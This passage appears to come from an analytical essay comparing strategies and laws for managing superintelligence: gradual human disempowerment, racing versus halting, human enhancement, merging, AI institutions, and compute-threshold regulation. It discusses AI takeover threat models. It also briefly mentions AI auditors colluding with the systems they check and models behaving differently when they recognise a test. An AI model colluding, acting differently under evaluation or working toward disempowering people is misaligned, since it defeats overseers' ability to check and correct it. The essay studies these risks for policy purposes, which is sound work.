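This argument is convincing about sudden, obvious attacks but less so about slow harm that nobody feels responsible for. Tobacco companies also consisted of people, and enough of them were willing to sell a product that kills millions a year, because the deaths came decades later and each employee did only a small part of the work. Corporate misconduct is therefore good evidence that incentives can lead ordinary people into very harmful projects, though it is weak evidence about what an AI would want.

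A company can also lose these restraints. If AI agents replaced its managers, lawyers and engineers, it would have the same incentives but far fewer people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. The comparison between companies and AI becomes more useful as AI replaces more of their staff.

### Losing control without a superintelligence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern from companies to the whole of society. It argues that people could gradually lose control of their future through ordinary AI progress, without any single superintelligence or any AI that plots against them.

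One argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures spread only if people take them up. Because they are needed, people can bargain, strike or refuse.

As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, that bargaining power shrinks. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, so each firm has a reason to replace them even if all the managers would prefer that no firm did. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' goodwill. Oil states are a partial precedent, since governments that can fund themselves from oil often give their people less say.

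The losses can also reinforce each other. Companies with few human employees could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could let them replace more people. AI-written news and entertainment could make the change seem natural. Voters can normally use the state to correct economic problems, but only while the state still responds to them.

One reply is that AI systems that did what their users wanted could give them very good advice, including whether a policy would take away their influence and how to prevent that. This would help, since many past mistakes came from people not seeing what was happening. But competition can trap even people who understand it perfectly, as the fishing example shows, and advice is most useful to those who have the power to act on it.

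Another reply is that people can keep political influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments still seek their support because they vote. However, pensioners live among younger people who do work, who love them and who expect to be old themselves. No large country has tested whether the vote alone would be enough to preserve that influence if almost nobody's work were needed.

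People could also use their remaining power to secure their position early, for example by taxing AI companies and giving every citizen a share in them. Their success would depend largely on acting before those companies can block the laws. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a plausible mechanism, but they can't say how strong it is or how long the process would take. A society that noticed the early stages might also reverse them.

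A gradual loss of control may be harder to notice than a hostile superintelligence, which people could at least recognise and try to resist. Each step could be legal, profitable and popular with the people who took it, and stopping might never look urgent.

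## Deciding whether to build AI first, wait or forbid it

Purpose-built AI looks like the fastest route to superintelligence and one of the more dangerous. People who accept both points still disagree about what to do. Some want careful developers to build it before careless ones do. Others want to delay it until people or institutions are better prepared, or want governments to forbid it. Much of this disagreement comes from their different beliefs about the other routes.

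### Building AI first

Good opened his 1965 essay, written during the Cold War, by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In a 1998 biographical note, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

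His original claim holds only if going without the machine is more dangerous than hurrying to build it. Suppose that building it now carries a 30 per cent risk of permanent catastrophe, while all other dangers together carry a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. Waiting a year then adds about 0.14 percentage points to the risk (0.2 per cent of the 70 per cent chance that all goes well). The wait is worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the 30 per cent by more than that, and even slow progress should be enough. Someone who favours hurrying therefore has to believe that the other dangers are much greater, or that people would learn almost nothing by waiting. They could also count the roughly 60 million people who die each year, some of whom a superintelligence might save.

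Developers mostly argue instead that somebody else will build it if they don't. Anthropic says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be among the leaders. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and adds that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

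Joining a race can also make it faster. Suppose a careless developer would bring a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careful one 20 per cent. If the careful developer enters and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 30 per cent. But if its entry makes both developers hurry, and hurrying adds 10 percentage points to each risk, the average returns to 40 per cent. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument for joining is weaker than its advocates suggest.

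The "somebody else" in this argument can only be another AI developer, because enhanced people and human emulations are decades away and give no laboratory a reason to hurry now. An agreement that bound every leading AI developer would remove most of the pressure, so the case for building first depends on such an agreement being impossible.

Yudkowsky made that assumption in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk that compared AI with human enhancement. He argued that the brain did not evolve to be upgraded, and that trying to upgrade it might be like trying to make a jumbo jet by inflating a bird. Work on safe AI would have done no harm if enhancement turned out to be far easier than AI, but waiting for enhancement could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier. He concluded that deliberately holding back from AI would help only in a narrow range of cases. That follows if only careful people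 hold back, but the range is much wider if everyone does.

Developers are now building AI while promising to limit the pace. Kaplan writes that because Anthropic is uncertain about alignment, developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a round of improvement takes three months, adding 14 days to each would reduce the rounds from four a year to about three and a half. That is a significant delay for the company, but it would not change which route to superintelligence arrives first.

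OpenAI proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, reads this as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He is right if each developer judges its own safeguards, but the proposal would mean much more if an outside body judged them and could refuse permission to proceed.

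### Making people smarter first

By 2025 Yudkowsky had reversed his recommendation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the goals those systems end up with. They expect a superintelligence made this way to kill everyone, and call for a worldwide halt. They regard making people smarter as one of the more promising ways to bring the halt to an end.

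The best argument for enhancing people before building superintelligent AI is that alignment may have to work the first time. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure with superintelligent AI might leave nobody to learn from it. Understanding the problem beforehand would then matter more than trial and error, and cleverer people might understand it well enough. They might also be better at recognising that a plan isn't ready.

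The strategy needs a halt that lasts until those people are working. Children selected in 2027 would start research around 2050, and greatly enhanced ones around 2064 even on optimistic assumptions. If a halt had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of lasting until 2050 and a 47 per cent chance of lasting until 2064. If the yearly chance of collapse were 5 per cent, those figures would fall to 31 and 15 per cent. Governments have kept some arms agreements going for half a century, but this one would become harder to maintain each year as chips got cheaper.

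Modest enhancement also has to compete with recruiting people who are already highly intelligent. If a million couples each chose the best of ten embryos, about 3,400 more of their children would have an IQ above 145. The United States already has around 450,000 people at that level, and hardly any of them work on AI safety. Hiring a few thousand of them would be cheaper and about two decades faster. So the case for enhancement depends on producing people beyond the existing range of intelligence, where the biology is least certain.

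A halt could still be right even if human enhancement failed, because it would give ordinary researchers more time. The case for it depends on how dangerous AI is and whether countries would comply. Yudkowsky and Soares weaken their case if readers conclude that the only reason for a halt is to wait for enhanced geniuses.

### Merging with machines

Elon Musk has presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI by joining it. Altman argued in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that merging is probably the best outcome people can hope for. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

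Merging would remove the conflict by leaving no separate machine side. It would also give the benefits of superintelligence to many people, not just the owners of a few data centres. Both hopes assume the human part of a merged mind would stay in charge of the machine part.

Kurzweil's figure makes that doubtful. If merging made a person a million times as intelligent, nearly all the thinking would happen in the cloud, and people can direct it only through a very slow channel. If the machine part had bad goals, attaching a person to it would not correct them. Developers would still have to solve the alignment problem first, and once they had, people would be much safer without merging too. Whoever ran the computers could also change or disconnect most of every customer's mind.

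Altman has since linked the limits he wants on AI to human ability, saying in a statement Landymore quotes that they can rise over time, partly "as human capabilities grow". The effect of such limits depends on how human ability is measured. Suppose a rule lets AI score at most twice as high as people, and people working alone score 100. The limit is then 200. If people using that AI also score 200, and the rule counts that as human ability, the limit rises to 400, and then to 800 with the next AI. The rule would restrain AI only if it measured people without their AI.

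### Improving institutions

Weyl objects to treating AI as a separate mind. According to the Harvard Gazette, he thinks separating digital systems from people makes the systems less useful, and also dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He recommends tools that help communities discover what they agree on, such as Polis, which Taiwan's government has used to show people where opposing groups hold similar views. When asked whether East or West would win the AI race, he compared it to a race towards a wall, in which the winner is whoever swerves.

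Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. They compare the usual way of training AI to behave well, in which people rate its answers, to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it could work for billions of agents. They argue that courts don't depend on every judge being virtuous, because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury constrain whoever fills them. Agents could have similar roles. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might check whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional.

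This is the only strategy that helps whichever route comes first, and governments could start now. But an auditor has to understand what it audits. Evans and colleagues themselves point out that a financial regulator with spreadsheets can't police trading by advanced AI. Governments would therefore need AI about as capable as the companies', and they would probably buy it from the same few developers. An auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same things, and two such systems might also collude easily.

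Evans and colleagues argue that fear of a single superintelligent mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". This is a weak argument against a ban. If nobody can build such a mind, forbidding it does little harm beyond the expense of enforcement, but if somebody can, the lack of a ban could be catastrophic. The argument has force only if the ban also covers useful systems or draws attention away from networks, and those are good reasons to draft a ban carefully. Commercial incentives also still favour ever more capable single models.

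### Speeding up protection and slowing down danger

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a principle that applies across these strategies. He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that could cause extinction, and speed up the ones that protect against them. He assumed that people will eventually develop most possible technologies unless research stops altogether, so they have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over which ones are eventually developed.

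Suppose a dangerous form of AI is 5 years away and a reliable way of controlling it is 8 years away. People would be exposed to the danger for 3 years. If all research went a quarter faster, the dates would be 4 and 6.4 years away, and the exposure would still last 2.4 years. Delaying the AI by 3 years, or developing the control method 3 years sooner, would remove the exposure completely. Promoting or opposing technology in general therefore does much less to reduce the exposure than changing either date separately.

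This decision is difficult because one line of research often helps another. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough for hundreds of millions of people to use, which brought in money for more capable models. Research on brain emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation. Enhanced people would speed up both AI and safety work. In 2014 Bostrom offered the plausible but untested view that they would help safety more, because building AI can proceed by trial and error while controlling it depends on foresight.

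By this principle, better computer security, tests for dangerous abilities and institutions that notice trouble early are worth pursuing, because they do little to make AI more capable. The automation of AI research is the clearest candidate for slowing down. Embryo selection seems mildly protective, but it would take effect too late to matter unless AI development is halted first.

### Testing the rules on five systems

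Anyone who wants to delay or forbid superintelligence has to define it in a way that a court or inspector can apply. Five systems are useful for testing a definition: a single large model, a network of modest agents run by a hundred firms, an emulated brain, a group of greatly enhanced people, and a company whose staff use AI in their work.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement's preamble describes systems that could outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together, and a system might meet the first standard years before the second. "Developing" also suggests intention, so the call doesn't clearly apply to a network that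 nobody planned. These ambiguities are acceptable in a petition but would cause problems in a law.

MIRI's draft treaty, from November 2025, is much more exact. It would forbid using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further, and would place clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips under monitoring. The chip threshold is consistent with the training limit, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. This assumes that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which training might use 40 per cent.

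An emulation would need roughly 20,000 such chips at present, so inspectors would certainly notice it. They might have no grounds to stop it under the training limits, because nobody trains an emulation. The draft would also forbid superintelligence itself, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but that rule is hard to apply before the system exists. A network could escape the rules more easily. A hundred firms with 16 chips each would together have 1,600 chips and nothing to declare, and they could run models that the treaty allows.

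California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use training to define what they cover. SB 53 covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not apply to a laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

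AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws with a similar one in Illinois and says they cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Even where they apply, they mostly require developers to disclose information. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake. SB 53 may have missed the hack partly because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only when death or injury results. California may soon go further, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces the next steps towards mandatory standards.

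The only bill in Congress named after superintelligence sets the lowest threshold. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise their September 2026 bill as a ban on AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. Matching people broadly is closer to the usual definition of AGI, and a court might decide that products already on sale qualify. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the standard as a system that "exceeds" human ability, which would be a noticeably higher threshold. The difference matters because the penalties include prison terms of up to 20 years and the "corporate death penalty".

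The bill's other definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining" the American government. This definition handles networks better because it is based on what a system could do, not how it was made. But a well-run propaganda program might undermine a government while being far from superintelligent. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it.

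Three other proposals have better prospects. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The revised **FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, whose duties varied with the size of the developer.
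- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of research.

SAFE comes closest to addressing the danger that developers themselves describe, since it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay its biggest problem, because most measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent pace, AI models would set about a dozen new records on Epoch AI's capability index in that time.

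| Rule | Single large model | Network of modest agents | Emulated brain | Enhanced people | Company run with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 call for a prohibition | Yes | Only if someone sets out to build it | Unclear | Probably not | Only its AI, if superhuman alone |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, above 10²⁴ operations | Mostly not | Monitored, but the training limits don't fit | No | Only its chips and any training |
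| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Not if every model is smaller | No | No | Only if it trains frontier models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, perhaps including current ones | Probably, if a network is one "system" | Possibly | No | Its AI, if that matches people |
| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE | Yes | Advanced members, one at a time | Unclear | No | Mainly through the AI's developer |

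None of the rules covers enhanced people, which is sensible for now. MIRI leaves them out deliberately, because banning enhancement would rule out one of its possible solutions. Rules for emulations can also wait, because nobody could build a human emulation for many years. Covering networks and companies run with AI is more urgent because they already exist, and approving each model separately would not show what the models can do together or with people.

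### Why a limit on computing doesn't hold still

Legislators like computing thresholds because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. Thresholds work as long as ability depends closely on computing, but in December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that the two are already only loosely connected.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes the relevant part of Kaplan's article. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. The figure includes the later stages of training, and some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Under SB 53, they would not count as frontier models.

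The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, because that makes it a frontier developer. But the duties that apply to each frontier model wouldn't apply to its smaller ones, and a company whose models were all below the threshold wouldn't be covered at all. Other leading models are well above the threshold. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is nine times the threshold. It also says that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a regulator couldn't rely on outside estimates.

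Better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, a model that now needs m times the limit will fit under it after log m / log g years. The three rates in the table are the lower, middle and higher estimates of yearly progress in training methods.

| Computing needed now | Efficiency grows 1.9 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
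|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times the limit | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The lower row applies to MIRI's treaty. If research continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ within three to seven years, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. A research ban would slow these efficiency gains but is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips and can't see what a small team has worked out on a whiteboard.

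backslashN worries that the Anthropic figures are bad news for most proposed treaties. One of them, known as Plan A, would publish improvements in training methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than its designers thought, a secret project could manage with a smaller cluster, and the pause could not last as long. A commenter in the thread gives a partial answer, that what matters is how much computing the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that even with the latest methods a developer would need about 10²⁶ to match it. If so, today's threshold is close to the right place for the most capable models, but it won't be for long.

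A lower limit on training computation would allow more time but would also cover many harmless models. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million on H100 chips, and 10²⁴ about $1.4 million, which many universities and start-ups could afford. No limit on training computation helps with networks, because the computation used to train a model is the same whether the owner runs one copy or a million.

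The obvious replacement is pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed using to set limits. It adjusts automatically for better methods, but networks, emulations and companies don't have a single loss.

Regulators would do better to use a computing threshold, lowered every year, only to decide which developers to examine. Restrictions would then depend on tests of what a system can do. For networks and AI-run companies, the tests would have to cover the whole system with its usual tools. Such tests are slower and easier to dispute than a count of operations. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so regulators would also need access to developers' internal systems.

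### Matching beliefs to strategies

These strategies can be combined, but each makes sense only if certain beliefs are true.

| Belief | Strategy it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will build superintelligent AI whatever anyone does, and careful developers are much safer | Build AI first, with outside control over the pace | Joining the race may make it more dangerous |
| Present methods can't make superintelligent AI safe, and a halt could last for decades | Forbid it, and enhance people meanwhile | Better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken a halt every year |
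| Safety research improves steadily, but a halt could last only a few years | Slow AI down, and spend the time on safety and institutions | Developers may resume before the work is finished |
| People could still direct a mind that was mostly machine | Merge with machines | The link is slow, and the machine part needs good goals anyway |
| Superintelligence will come from many agents working together | Test and regulate whole networks, with a legally responsible owner for each agent | One developer's model may get there first |
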